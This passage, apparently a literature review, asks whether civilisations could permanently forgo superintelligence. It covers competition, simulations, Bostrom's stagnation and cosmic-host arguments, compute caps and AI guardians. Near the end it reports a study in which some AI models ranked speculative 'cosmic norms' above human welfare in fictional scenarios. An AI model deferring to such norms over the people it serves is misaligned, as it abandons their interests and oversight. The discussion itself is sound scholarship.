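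The remaining condition is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a community ignore its competitors. Some people of the Andaman Islands remained hunter-gatherers because for a long time no farmers had ships that could reach them. Assadi doesn't know whether future technology will favour defence or attack. The expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies from one another, but only after tens of billions of years.

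He combines the conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If each factor is 80 per cent, the bound is about 51 per cent. Someone who wants it below 1 per cent has to put each factor at roughly 20 per cent, which requires a good deal of confidence in world government, treaties and defence. The bound holds only if competition always prevails when all three conditions are absent. Applying it to the probability of superintelligence also requires assuming that competition rewards superintelligence.

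Assadi suggests that AI able to do nearly all human work might help people choose their future, because it need not age and people could restore it to an earlier state if its goals drifted. A civilisation that gave up such AI along with superintelligence would lose one possible means of controlling competition. Assadi leaves out meetings between civilisations from different planets, but notes that each meeting would raise the problem again.

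### Competing now and choosing later

Competition might continue without determining what anyone values. Far-sighted agents could compete as hard as their rivals until they were safe, then use what they had won to pursue their own values. Assadi attributes early versions of this idea to the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. If this strategy works, selection does not favour agents who love conquest over agents who love art.

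The main objection is that agents in a long contest have to copy themselves, redesign themselves and delegate, and those who insist that every successor share their values must spend time and resources checking. Agents who are content for any successor of theirs to hold power can skip the checks and move faster. Similarly, a country may lose control of its colonies and still influence the world more than a cautious neighbour that never founded any. The strength of this pressure would depend on how easily advanced minds could verify what their successors want, which nobody knows. A singleton that suppressed internal rivals might remove much of the pressure.

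The outcome of this dispute matters less than it seems for a civilisation that abstains from building superintelligence. Competing now and choosing later can protect a goal, such as making art or living in peace. But superintelligence is a means of competing, so if winning requires it, a civilisation that adopts this strategy has to stop abstaining and build it, even though it might keep all its other values.

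### De Visscher's simulation

The chemical engineer Alex De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to estimate which kind of intelligence prevails in the universe. He started from the Drake equation:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

*N* is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. *R*\* is the rate at which stars form, *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars with planets and *n*ₑ is the number of potentially habitable planets per star. The next three factors are the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and *L* is how long such a civilisation lasts on average.

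Since most of these values are unknown, De Visscher drew each at random from a wide range and repeated the calculation at least 100,000 times. He did this for biological civilisations and for AI. He assumed that between 1 and 100 per cent of intelligent species learn to communicate across interstellar space. To get the share that build an AI able to do so, he squared that fraction, which treats building the AI as a second hurdle as high as the first. The range for AI therefore runs from 0.01 to 100 per cent. He then tried three assumptions about lifetimes, with these results for the Milky Way:

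| Median lifetime, biological | Median lifetime, AI | AI dominant | Biology dominant | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 million years | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| 1 million years | 1 million years | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| 1,000 years | 100 million years | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

For the visible universe, AI was dominant in more than 99.5 per cent of runs under all three assumptions.

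These percentages depend on how De Visscher defined dominance. He counted the galaxy as dominated by AI if a run produced more than one AI, however many biological civilisations there were. With equal lifetimes, the median number of biological civilisations was about 68 and the median number of AIs was below one, yet AI still counted as dominant in nearly half the runs. His reason for this definition is that AI would spread much faster than living things, which may be true but is an assumption of the simulation.

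The simulation can't be evidence that AI must arise, because the chance of its arising is one of the inputs. That chance is never zero, and even a very small one will produce an AI somewhere if enough intelligent species exist. When De Visscher made life itself far rarer, about 70 per cent of his simulated universes contained no detectable intelligence. At most, the results support the existence claim if we assume that each species has some chance of building AI. They don't support the loss claim, because the equation doesn't include any way for one civilisation to harm another. De Visscher expects an AI that came across an unrelated biological species to ignore or study it, because the species would be neither a threat nor a resource.

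### Selection between stars

For selection among civilisations to work as it did among farmers and hunter-gatherers, many civilisations must exist, differ in whether they build superintelligence, pass that difference on to their descendants, and meet each other. Nobody knows how many exist or how much they differ.

Colonies may inherit their culture too faithfully for much evolution to occur. Robin Hanson argued that interstellar colonists would evolve towards ever faster expansion, because they would spread in short hops and change a little with each new generation of colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that probes could fly straight from the home system to distant galaxies. As few as two steps might then separate the original culture from its farthest colony, leaving little opportunity to evolve. If they are right, a civilisation that chose not to build superintelligence could spread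 widely without its colonies drifting towards it.

A difference in growth can still matter after a single round of expansion. If 999 civilisations abstain and keep to one star each, while one other builds a superintelligence and takes a billion stars, more than 99.999 per cent of inhabited stars belong to a civilisation with superintelligence. The other 999 civilisations are still abstaining, though. Farmers harmed hunter-gatherers because they wanted the same land, but a faster-growing civilisation does no harm to neighbours it never reaches.

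Distance also weakens the pressure to imitate. In Dafoe's account, groups adopt a technology because they can see a rival gaining on them, but light from another galaxy arrives far too late for a civilisation to see this happening. Distance doesn't rule out conquest after a long delay, however. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than two and a half million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago.

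Superintelligent civilisations might also become typical by surviving longer, even if they never met any others. Dick cites estimates that a comet or asteroid large enough to bring down a civilisation strikes Earth about once every 300,000 years. If superintelligence helped civilisations survive such disasters, most of the very old ones would have it. But a civilisation could probably learn to deflect asteroids, or settle a second planet, without superintelligence.

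Selection inside a civilisation doesn't depend on contact between civilisations, because laboratories and states on one planet are in constant contact with each other. A civilisation with no neighbours within a billion light-years would still have to keep its own members from building superintelligence for as long as it lasted.

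## How scenarios without superintelligence are built, and whether they could last

In the 2022 essay, Soares avoids the problem of how a civilisation would restrain its own members by supposing that humans live in a computer simulation, and that whoever runs it stops them from ever developing advanced AI or radically raising their own intelligence. The assumption is openly artificial, but he doesn't find the scenario believable without something like it. If humans really went without superintelligence for ever, he would assume that they had fallen under a permanent "bioconservative dictatorship", a regime that forbids people to remake human nature with technology.

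### What the simulator does

The assumption separates how a civilisation would fare without superintelligence from how it could come to be without it. Similarly, we can ask how healthy Americans would have been in the 1920s without alcohol by imagining that yeast stopped fermenting sugar. But to find out what Prohibition did, we have to account for the bootleggers, the police and the people who drank bad liquor.

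Soares's simulator blocks one kind of technology perfectly, without informers or prisons, and lets people do whatever else they like. Since nothing else changes, this is a fair way to ask what superintelligence is worth. But we can learn little from it about a civilisation that has to enforce its own ban, because surveillance and punishment might shape life there more than the missing technology does.

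People who can't build superintelligence are also worse placed than people who have decided not to, because the latter might keep their chip factories and alignment research, and reverse their decision if they saw rivals coming. Soares guesses that expanding aliens might be visible in the night sky for a few million years before they reached us. He calls that a short time, and it is by astronomical standards, but a civilisation that already knew how to build superintelligence could presumably do it much faster. His four-to-one odds apply to people who never have the option of building it.

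The assumption is even stranger if taken literally, because a simulator that could stop every laboratory on Earth could probably stop an invasion too. The thought experiment works only if we ignore the simulator after it has stopped the laboratories.

### If nobody ever comes

Soares also considers a humanity that never builds superintelligence and never loses its territory to aliens or their AI. He gives odds for how its future would turn out, which are as rough as his other numbers:

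| Outcome | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of the future's potential value | 10 | 14% |
| Less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of glorious, merely human civilisations | 50 | 68% |
| Less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of fairly happy people of 2022 | 2 | 3% |
| Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
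| The same, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 1 | 1% |
| About as bad as physically possible | about 0 | about 0% |

Soares gives the top two rows a combined probability of about four in five, which is surprising because he thinks giving up superintelligence for good would be a catastrophe. Most of the explanation is that the second row covers everything from just under 95 per cent of the possible value down to what may be a tiny fraction. It can therefore include splendid futures that are still orders of magnitude worse than one with a fully aligned superintelligence. Soares's default guess is that a future without superintelligence would be that much worse.

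Soares's optimism depends on people always being free to leave and start afresh. He expects some societies to collapse under their own bureaucracy. If there is room to expand, "pilgrims" can branch off and try new ways of organising themselves, and eventually people no cleverer than we are will settle a great many stars and make good use of them. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that humanity falls into a bad state, such as a stable totalitarian regime, and never gets out.

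Leaving makes it less likely that all of humanity ends up under a regime it can't escape. If each settlement has an even chance of this, independently of the others, then a humanity with one settlement has an even chance of being trapped for good. With ten settlements, the chance that all of them are trapped is about one in a thousand.

The same arithmetic makes a ban less likely to hold as the number of settlements grows. If each settlement has an independent 5 per cent chance of ever building superintelligence, the chance that none of them does is 60 per cent with ten settlements and 0.6 per cent with a hundred. The freedom to leave a bad government also lets splinter groups go elsewhere to build what the ban forbids.

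Soares's scenario can combine the freedom with the ban because its simulator follows the pilgrims wherever they go. A real civilisation would have to send inspectors after them. How much freedom the pilgrims kept would depend on what the inspectors looked for, since a rule against large data centres leaves more room for new ways of living than a rule against dissent.

### How a pause could become permanent

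The dictatorship Soares has in mind is a case of what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom distinguished three forms of it. In an unrecovered collapse, people lose much of their technology and never regain it. In recurrent collapse, they regain it and lose it again in an endless cycle. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity.

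Only a plateau resembles deliberate abstention. A collapsed civilisation has no superintelligence because it can't build one, and it lacks much else too. Recurrent collapse is also hard to believe over very long periods, because each recovery is another chance to get past the point where earlier civilisations fell.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, describes how humanity might get stuck without anyone planning it. In his scenario, AI becomes widely stigmatised, and governments set up institutions that can monitor and police its development worldwide. These institutions have an interest in prolonging and widening their mandates. Meanwhile, AI that falls well short of superintelligence offers new means of control. It can censor unwelcome opinions automatically, and it can discourage people from holding them with lie detectors and software that infers their attitudes from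 what they write. Bostrom thinks a permanent, worldwide lock-in may have been impossible until now but may soon become possible.

He doubts that anyone would notice in time. He puts the current yearly risk of extinction quite low but isn't sure that the risk of permanent stagnation is also low. He suggests that if pirates seize a supertanker, the decisive moment may be when they climb aboard, perhaps unseen, rather than when the ship stops.

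Bostrom thinks a global moratorium would do more to raise the probability that nobody ever builds superintelligence than a single developer's pause of the same length. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer about a year ahead of its closest competitor works out how to build superintelligence but waits while it double-checks its safety mechanisms. In the other, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to impose a global moratorium on running any advanced model, shortly before superintelligence becomes possible. The developer can't prolong its pause indefinitely, because competitors eventually catch up. A moratorium is meant to stop everyone from catching up, and the forces behind it may grow stronger as attitudes harden and the enforcement agencies gain capacity and influence.

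How long the moratorium lasts depends on whether it becomes less likely to lapse over time. If it comes up for renewal every six months and always has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing, it will last five years on average and has about one chance in 34,000 of lasting fifty. If the chance of lapsing starts at 10 per cent and halves at each renewal, the moratorium has an 81 per cent chance of never ending.

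Bostrom cites no temporary ban that became permanent in this way, and bans can weaken as companies lobby against them and a new generation forgets the reasons for them. Progress in the rest of science also makes a ban harder to maintain, so a moratorium could become permanent only if policing improved faster than evasion. This is why the new means of control matter so much to his account. He also concedes that haste could have the same result as delay, if a race to superintelligence led to a conflict that permanently ruined the world.

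People living on a comfortable plateau might not feel that anything had gone wrong, although the word "stagnation" implies it, because most of what a mature civilisation could have achieved would have come later and benefited others. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing leaves out those later people and defers the question of how to minimise existential risk to future work, which he may never do.

### The case for lasting restraint

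Bostrom also gives a good argument that a civilisation could go very far without superintelligence. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", which the reading guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises. A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton with them could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and alert to existential risks, and "singleton" here means internally coordinated and without opponents. The threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence already passes it.

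This is plausible because a wise singleton can take its time. If one starship design fails, it can try another a thousand years later. It doesn't need to spend anything on weapons or risk its survival to stay ahead of rivals. It can keep accumulating knowledge, which humans do well. One participant in the guide's online discussion pointed out that the enormous rise in human abilities over the past 20,000 years came mostly from culture and can't be explained by changes in human intelligence.

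A civilisation therefore does not need superintelligence to spread beyond its home planet. But a wise singleton is united and unopposed by definition, and the threshold gives no reason to expect that a real civilisation would be either.

Another argument for restraint is that fast growth may be unsustainable. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, question the assumption that intelligent species expand exponentially. Exponentially growing human populations often, and perhaps always, use up resources faster than nature replaces them. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, are just as intelligent but have not grown exponentially. If civilisations elsewhere face similar limits, the fast-growing ones will slow down or collapse, which would explain why we see no galactic empires. Slow-growing ones might still settle other planets, but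 they wouldn't have filled the galaxy yet.

Physics supports these scenarios insofar as exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. Growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply consumption by about 10⁴³ in 10,000 years, while even ships moving at the speed of light could reach only the stars within 10,000 light-years.

However, a civilisation can keep expanding without growing exponentially as a whole. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses an example from the engineer Colin McInnes, in which a civilisation lets its frontier settlements grow exponentially but enforces limits in older regions where resources run short. No part of such a civilisation would have to collapse.

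Slow growth is also compatible with superintelligence, which could manage a civilisation of constant size for a billion years. Haqq-Misra and Baum give a reason to expect quiet civilisations, but no reason to expect that such civilisations have refused superintelligence. Likavčan (2024), in *The Grass of the Universe*, reasons that if they are right, any lasting civilisation will tend to have a steady or shrinking economy. That might deprive AI developers of the growing supply of chips and electricity they have relied on so far. But a steady economy of today's size could still support a great deal of AI research, and better algorithms don't require more power.

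Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a mechanism that would force civilisations to choose between restraint and collapse. They start from research on cities by Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and total energy use rise faster than population. Many of these quantities grow roughly as the population *N* raised to a power β of about 1.2. In Bettencourt and colleagues' model, a population with such a β grows at the rate

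d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*₀/*E*)*N*^β − (*R*/*E*)*N*

Here *Y*₀ sets the scale of the resources available, *R* is the amount needed to maintain one person, and *E* is the amount needed to add another. If β is greater than 1, a growing population reaches infinity in a finite time. Wong and Bartlett call this a singularity, in a sense unrelated to AI. Since no population can become infinite, the society must either collapse or find an innovation that resets the equation, and then it grows towards the next singularity.

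The time between resets is roughly proportional to 1/*N*^(β−1). With β at 1.2, a society that grows tenfold has 37 per cent less time to find its next innovation, and one that grows a thousandfold has a quarter of the time. Wong and Bartlett conjecture that the internet is turning the world into one such city. Eventually an innovation comes too late, and the civilisation suffers "asymptotic burnout".

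To avoid burnout, a civilisation needs a "homeostatic awakening". It has to understand where it is heading, and then discover in time how to put stability and well-being ahead of growth. Wong and Bartlett think humans have begun to understand where they are heading but haven't yet discovered how to change course.

Wong and Bartlett mention some smaller awakenings as grounds for hope. Governments banned substances that were destroying the ozone layer. The number of nuclear warheads fell from more than 70,000 during the Cold War to under 14,000. An international moratorium on whaling, agreed in 1982, helped humpback whales recover. These restraints are only decades old, though, and a country that broke one would gain far less power than a superintelligence might bring. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals, and whaling was already declining for other reasons, as Wong and Bartlett acknowledge.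 The nuclear powers gave up many warheads but kept enough to deter each other, whereas abstaining from superintelligence means having none.

Wong and Bartlett say that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis, apart from its basis in general patterns of life on Earth. The hypothesis requires an equation for cities to apply also to entire planets and to aliens, and they acknowledge that cities may be peculiar to life on Earth. An awakened civilisation might still build a superintelligence if it found one useful for keeping its planet stable. But Wong and Bartlett warn that if exchanges between machines came to dominate society, β might rise above 2, and a civilisation would then reach a hard limit to its lifetime however quickly it innovated.

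In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre offers a plan that people could act on, which is to build powerful AI tools but stop short of superintelligence. He sees the danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. "Tool AI" avoids this combination. A program that designs medicines better than any chemist would be acceptable if it could do little else and acted only when people told it to.

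Governments would enforce this mainly by limiting computation. Aguirre wants legal caps on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, backed by security features in the chips. He thinks limiting computation is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He also wants strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

A cap on computation works only while superintelligence needs a lot of it. As researchers find more efficient methods, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and it might eventually restrict ordinary computers. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a dangerous machine may not always need a conspicuous data centre.

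Aguirre allows, however, that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely. His plan is therefore a delay rather than a permanent ban, though a civilisation that adopted it could decide never to build such systems.

### Who would guard the ban

Naudé cites an estimate that expanding rivals would arrive 500 million years from now. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting that long, its risk of failing in any given century would have to be about one in seven million, assuming the risk stays constant. No human institution has come anywhere near this reliability. The few that have lasted two thousand years have changed their aims several times.

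AI might keep an institution's goals stable for longer than people can. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI with human-level abilities across the board would remove the usual causes of institutional change. Human leaders die and their successors want different things, but digital minds need not die, and error correction can preserve a record of their values exactly. An institution could keep copies of its founding minds and consult them whenever later ones disagreed about its purpose. It could store these copies in many places, so that no local disaster would destroy them all, and employ AI workers who would never rebel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if such an institution could defend itself, it could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

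Their report partly answers a criticism that the writer Holden Karnofsky made of his own work. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admits that his case for societies that stay stable for billions of years is "pretty hand-wavy". It rested on some informal notes by Riedel rather than an in-depth technical report. The newer argument is more detailed, but it still concerns institutions that nobody has built.

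If it is right, the surest way to prevent superintelligence permanently is to have AI that is as capable as people enforce the ban. This AI need not be superintelligent, but it could do AI research as well as any human, and a million copies running at high speed might together amount to the superintelligence that the ban forbids. Aguirre's rules would already exclude such an AI, because it would be autonomous, general and as intelligent as a human expert.

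A civilisation could try to design a guardian that never improved itself and never stopped enforcing the ban. To trust it for millions of years, the civilisation would have to solve much of the alignment problem. If the civilisation had banned superintelligence because it couldn't align one, solving that problem would remove much of its reason for the ban.

The weaker tools that Bostrom describes avoid this difficulty but give less protection. Automatic censorship and lie detectors could help rulers control their subjects. They would be less useful for keeping the rulers themselves committed to the ban, because the rulers would grow old and be replaced by successors with other ideas. The rulers could also test one another, but only while most of them still believed in the ban.

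A strong enough taboo might need hardly any enforcement. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation might also become stable by accident, for instance if virtual worlds absorbed most of its people's attention. But for that stability to last, each new generation would have to lose interest in superintelligence too.

Distance makes policing harder. A colony a thousand light-years from the capital could run a forbidden project for at least two thousand years before ships sent in response could stop it. Every settlement would therefore need its own guardian that could act without orders and was certain to stay loyal without supervision. It is hard to see what could do that for millions of years except the kind of AI that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. A civilisation that stayed around one star would avoid this problem, but it would still be small when other civilisations arrived.

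### Rivals from outside

Alien rivals play a major role only in Soares's first scenario. His second assumes that no aliens or alien AI ever take over, so anyone who expects them to come can't rely on its high chance of a good future. Aguirre writes about companies and states on Earth.

The wise singleton has no rivals by definition, but it might use the time before any appear to prepare for them. Haqq-Misra and Baum give a range of 1 to 100 million years for a technological civilisation to spread through the galaxy. Hanson and colleagues expect us to first meet a grabby civilisation no sooner than about 200 million years from now. A patient and united humanity might therefore hold the whole Milky Way before it met anyone, even without superintelligence.

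It would then have an opponent, and we can't infer from the threshold how it would fare. In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in the reading guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable power. If he is right, a galaxy of human-level minds might withstand a more intelligent opponent. But the same history suggests that a comparatively small further step can bring a large gain in power.

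Unlike the other scenarios, the sustainability and burnout hypotheses explain why rivals would be absent. If every civilisation has to slow down or collapse before it can spread far, no rivals will arrive. That explanation fails if even one civilisation is an exception. Wong and Bartlett don't rule out a civilisation reaching galactic scale, and Haqq-Misra and Baum allow that a fast-growing civilisation might colonise the galaxy and collapse afterwards, which would be too late to protect any civilisation in its way. Superintelligence might even get a civilisation past burnout, if it could produce innovations as quickly as the equation demands. The exceptions would then be the civilisations that one without superintelligence had most reason to fear.

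Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a lasting institution must be able to defend itself. This is especially hard for an institution meant to prevent superintelligence. The more firmly its rules constrain its own members, the less it can change course when a rival appears. Its founders could allow an exception if astronomers see an expanding civilisation approaching, but anyone who wanted superintelligence would then have a motive to claim to have seen one.

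## The argument that older civilisations would want a cooperative newcomer

In his 2024 draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom treats other civilisations as a possible source of norms, rather than as the possible conquerors discussed so far. He suggests that humans may have reason to build superintelligence because older and more powerful beings would want them to, even if those beings can never come here. The draft is an outline, and he says it doesn't cover everything relevant to an overall judgement.

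### From a host to a reason to build

Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for whichever powerful beings have the preferences that dominate at the largest scale. He thinks a host probably exists, because it could exist in several ways. If we live in a computer simulation, somebody runs it. If the universe is infinite, as some astronomical evidence suggests, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some physical theories imply other universes, which could also have inhabitants. A god or a superintelligence that humans built later would count too.

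Hardly any of these possibilities require neighbours. Bostrom considers it far from certain, and arguably unlikely, that the observable universe contains another civilisation. The competition argument fails if nobody is within reach, but this argument could survive. However, most candidates for the host are superintelligent or have superintelligence, so the argument largely assumes the existence claim and can't support it.

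The host may also have norms, though its members could be at war, indifferent to each other or united. Bostrom suggests that advanced societies might converge on similar values once they have AI advisers and can redesign themselves. Societies that meet might also work out rules, as countries do. Even enemies can want a common norm, just as two countries at war might both welcome an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting.

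We would have a prudential reason to respect such norms if the host could affect us or anything we care about. A simulator could affect us directly, while a civilisation beyond our reach could affect things we care about in its region, if our concerns extend that far. For example, if humans care about animals wherever they live, a distant civilisation might treat its own animals better in the expectation that humans would promote its values in return.

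Bostrom also sees moral reasons. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to force it shut. The host might also understand morality better than we do, or its norms might be part of what morality is. The train comparison is weak in one respect, because the passengers have said what they want and the host, as far as anyone knows, has not.

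Bostrom (2022) had already guessed at the norms in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*. He suggested that newcomers should avoid harming things the host is likely to care about, support cooperation, be modest, and secure resources that cosmic norms could later govern. Under the last of these he added, with a question mark, preventing existential risks and building AI.

The 2024 draft argues that a host that cared about our region of space might want us to build a superintelligence, provided it expected the region to be better with one than without. Humans mostly don't know the host's norms, often don't want to follow them, and have almost no power beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms, understand the reasons for following them and apply them across the whole region.

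But Bostrom compares superintelligence with present-day humanity. A civilisation that abstained might be far more capable after a million years. If it resembled the wise singleton of his 2014 book, it could have spread widely, and it would have had a long time to think about what other minds want. It could also follow most of his 2022 guesses. The host would still gain from a superintelligence if the norms were too difficult for human-level minds to discover, but the gain might be much smaller than the draft implies.

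### Why this is not a prediction

Even if the host exists and wants us to build superintelligence, we may refuse out of ignorance, fear or disagreement. A host that can't reach us can't make us comply. A simulator could, but Bostrom thinks it might not. He compares it to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could inject the child with a serum that guaranteed this choice, but they might choose not to out of respect for the child's freedom.

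The argument therefore doesn't establish the compulsion claim. It gives only limited support to the loss claim, because a civilisation that disappointed an unreachable host would keep everything it had and miss out only on what the host might have done for its values elsewhere. But belief in a host, like belief in dangerous rivals, could alone lead a civilisation to build superintelligence.

### What a host would think of delay

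Bostrom considers whether the host would want us to hurry. A century means little on an astronomical timescale, though it would matter more to a host that cared about people alive today, around 60 million of whom die each year. Delay also lengthens a simulation that runs until superintelligence appears, which takes more computing, but it may reduce the computing needed for one that ends on a fixed date. Bostrom tentatively treats all these effects as minor.

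He gives more weight to the chance that delay ends in permanent stagnation and humans never build superintelligence. This is the only effect of delay on the host that he finds both important and reasonably clear.

Delay might also change what kind of superintelligence humans build, but he can't tell whether the host would prefer the result. More time may allow researchers to solve alignment. But if humans build superintelligence early, there may be less spare computing power for it to exploit, so its abilities might grow more gradually and leave more opportunity to correct it.

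An AI aligned with humans might not please the host either. Bostrom thinks the host might care most about whether the newcomer cooperates, which depends partly on how easily the newcomer's goals can be satisfied. He expects humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. Both options give one galaxy on average, so an AI that valued every additional galaxy equally would be indifferent between them, and more willing than humans to gamble on a conflict. If misaligned AIs tend to value resources this way, the host might prefer that humans solve alignment first, unless those AIs mostly share one goal. It might also be easier to give an AI modest goals than to align it fully with human wishes.

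A host could therefore object strongly to abstaining but hardly at all to waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that a century of safety research would raise the chance that a new superintelligence is cooperative from 50 to 90 per cent, but would add a 5 per cent chance that humans never build one. The chance of a cooperative newcomer would rise from 50 to about 86 per cent, and a host that cared only about this would want us to wait. If the century instead added a 50 per cent chance of never building one, the chance of a cooperative newcomer would fall to 45 per cent, and the same host would want us to hurry. We therefore can't tell from Bostrom's argument whether a host would want us to wait or hurry without estimating how often delays become permanent.

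### Coordination without contact

Most members of a host spread across an infinite universe could never exchange a signal. They might still coordinate through evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL (*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, 2023). The underlying idea, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality in 1983, is that people who reason alike should take into account that they will probably choose alike.

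Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, explain the argument with a game. You can take $1 for yourself or give $2 to an exact copy of yourself, who faces the same choice and whom you will never meet. Whatever the copy does, you get $1 more by taking the dollar. But the copy reasons as you do, so either you both give and receive $2 each, or you both take $1. Chi and Aldred conclude that you should give.

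Now suppose that two civilisations in unconnected galaxies face this choice. One wants there to be as many forests as possible, anywhere, and the other wants as much music as possible. Each can make one unit of what it wants or two units of what the other wants. If they choose alike with probability *q*, then:

- a civilisation that makes what the other wants can expect 2*q* units of what it wants itself;
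- a civilisation that makes what it wants can expect 1 + 2(1 − *q*).

Helping is better only if *q* is above 75 per cent. If it is 60 per cent, a civilisation can expect 1.2 units from helping and 1.8 from pleasing itself.

Two alien species may not reason as similarly as that. Chi and Aldred accept that the connection weakens progressively from a near-copy to a twin, a random human, a random alien and a random AI, but they argue that large numbers of agents can make up for this. Their model has a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values and the rest want things that don't matter to you. Each can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth of value spread evenly over everybody's goals. Your choice makes each agent with your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely. Your values then gain about $21 if you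 keep to your own goals and about $30 if you share. Nearly all of the $30 comes from agents who don't share your values.

If both connections were half as strong, sharing would still be better. But if only the connection with strangers were half as strong, sharing would be worth about $15, and keeping to your own goals would be better. The result depends on how much your choice reveals about strangers compared with people who share your values, and nobody has measured this for aliens. Chi and Aldred expect successful reasoners to become somewhat alike, but they acknowledge that others dispute this.

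The argument doesn't require civilisations to be able to repay those who help them. In another of Chi and Aldred's examples, A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. If all three reason alike and give, each ends up better off, even though no two of them trade with each other. A general norm of helping others who follow it could work the same way.

Not everyone accepts this way of making decisions. Causal decision theory, as philosophers usually read it, counts only what an action causes, so it recommends taking the dollar even when you are playing against your own copy. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that it would be foolish to cooperate with agents who follow that theory, because they won't return the favour. Willing cooperators might also split into factions. The paper gives the example of a magical brand that makes its bearers cooperate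 with each other. Bearers of brand X need not cooperate with bearers of brand Y, even if the brands are otherwise identical. The host might consist of many such groups, each with its own norms.

Even if such coordination works, it may not give us a reason to build superintelligence. Chi and Aldred's main practical suggestion is to make advanced AI cooperative towards other value systems, "insofar as we build AGI at all". AGI is AI with general abilities at about the human level. Their suggestion favours cooperative AI over uncooperative AI, but a civilisation that abstains from building advanced AI doesn't face that choice.

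### Where the argument could break

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, follows an earlier critique there of the assumptions behind the cosmic host. They form a chain in which each link depends on those before it:

1. Aliens and superintelligences are rational in a sense that we can reason about.
2. At least some of their civilisations can coordinate on a very large scale.
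3. These civilisations have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
4. Their preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what those preferences are.

Life on Earth gives some reason to doubt the first assumption. Octopuses are clever and dexterous but have no technology, and an alien species might be well adapted to its world without anything like our idea of a norm. The doubt is weaker for civilisations that have built superintelligence, since they must at least be able to plan and do science.

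Even rational civilisations might fail to coordinate on a norm, which is a standard that each party follows because it expects the others to. Civilisations that share a border may be able to check each other's behaviour near it, but not deep inside each other's territory. Those that never meet must rely on the others reasoning as they do. And if one civilisation is strong enough to impose a rule while losing almost nothing, the result is domination rather than a norm. It would still be prudent for weaker civilisations to obey, as it may be prudent for a shopkeeper to pay a protection racket, but they would have much less moral reason to do so.

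In the 2022 draft, Bostrom worries that if powerful actors shape the norms, weak ones may suffer. He answers that norms protecting the weak can still arise, for instance when one faction of an elite offers ordinary people a deal to defeat another faction. Powerful actors who care about the weak can also use their influence on their behalf. Both have happened among humans, but a newcomer with nothing to offer would have to hope that they had also happened among the host.

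Some advanced civilisations may have no preferences about distant regions. They might leave others alone on principle, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If the host includes only a small minority of mature civilisations, it is less clear why anyone else should follow its wishes.

Our reasons would also depend on who the host is. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic AI model, that raised this distinction. Deferring to powerful aliens would mostly be self-preservation. Learning that we live in a simulation would change our understanding of reality, and we would still have to work out what to value.

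Even a superintelligence could not discover by reasoning alone which civilisations exist. If it did discover the cosmic norms, it might not care about them. Bostrom says it would need moral motivation to follow any norm it had no selfish reason to follow. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* tested AI models from before the latest generation and found that their deference to cosmic norms varied with the model and its instructions. The models read 30 fictional scenarios and chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. Most tended to rank cosmic norms last. Google's Gemini 3 Pro put them first in 18 per cent of cases, and in 35 per cent after reading a set of principles that treated a host as 90 per cent likely. Most of the tests used only three runs, so they are weak evidence even about current AI.

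### If the host would rather we didn't

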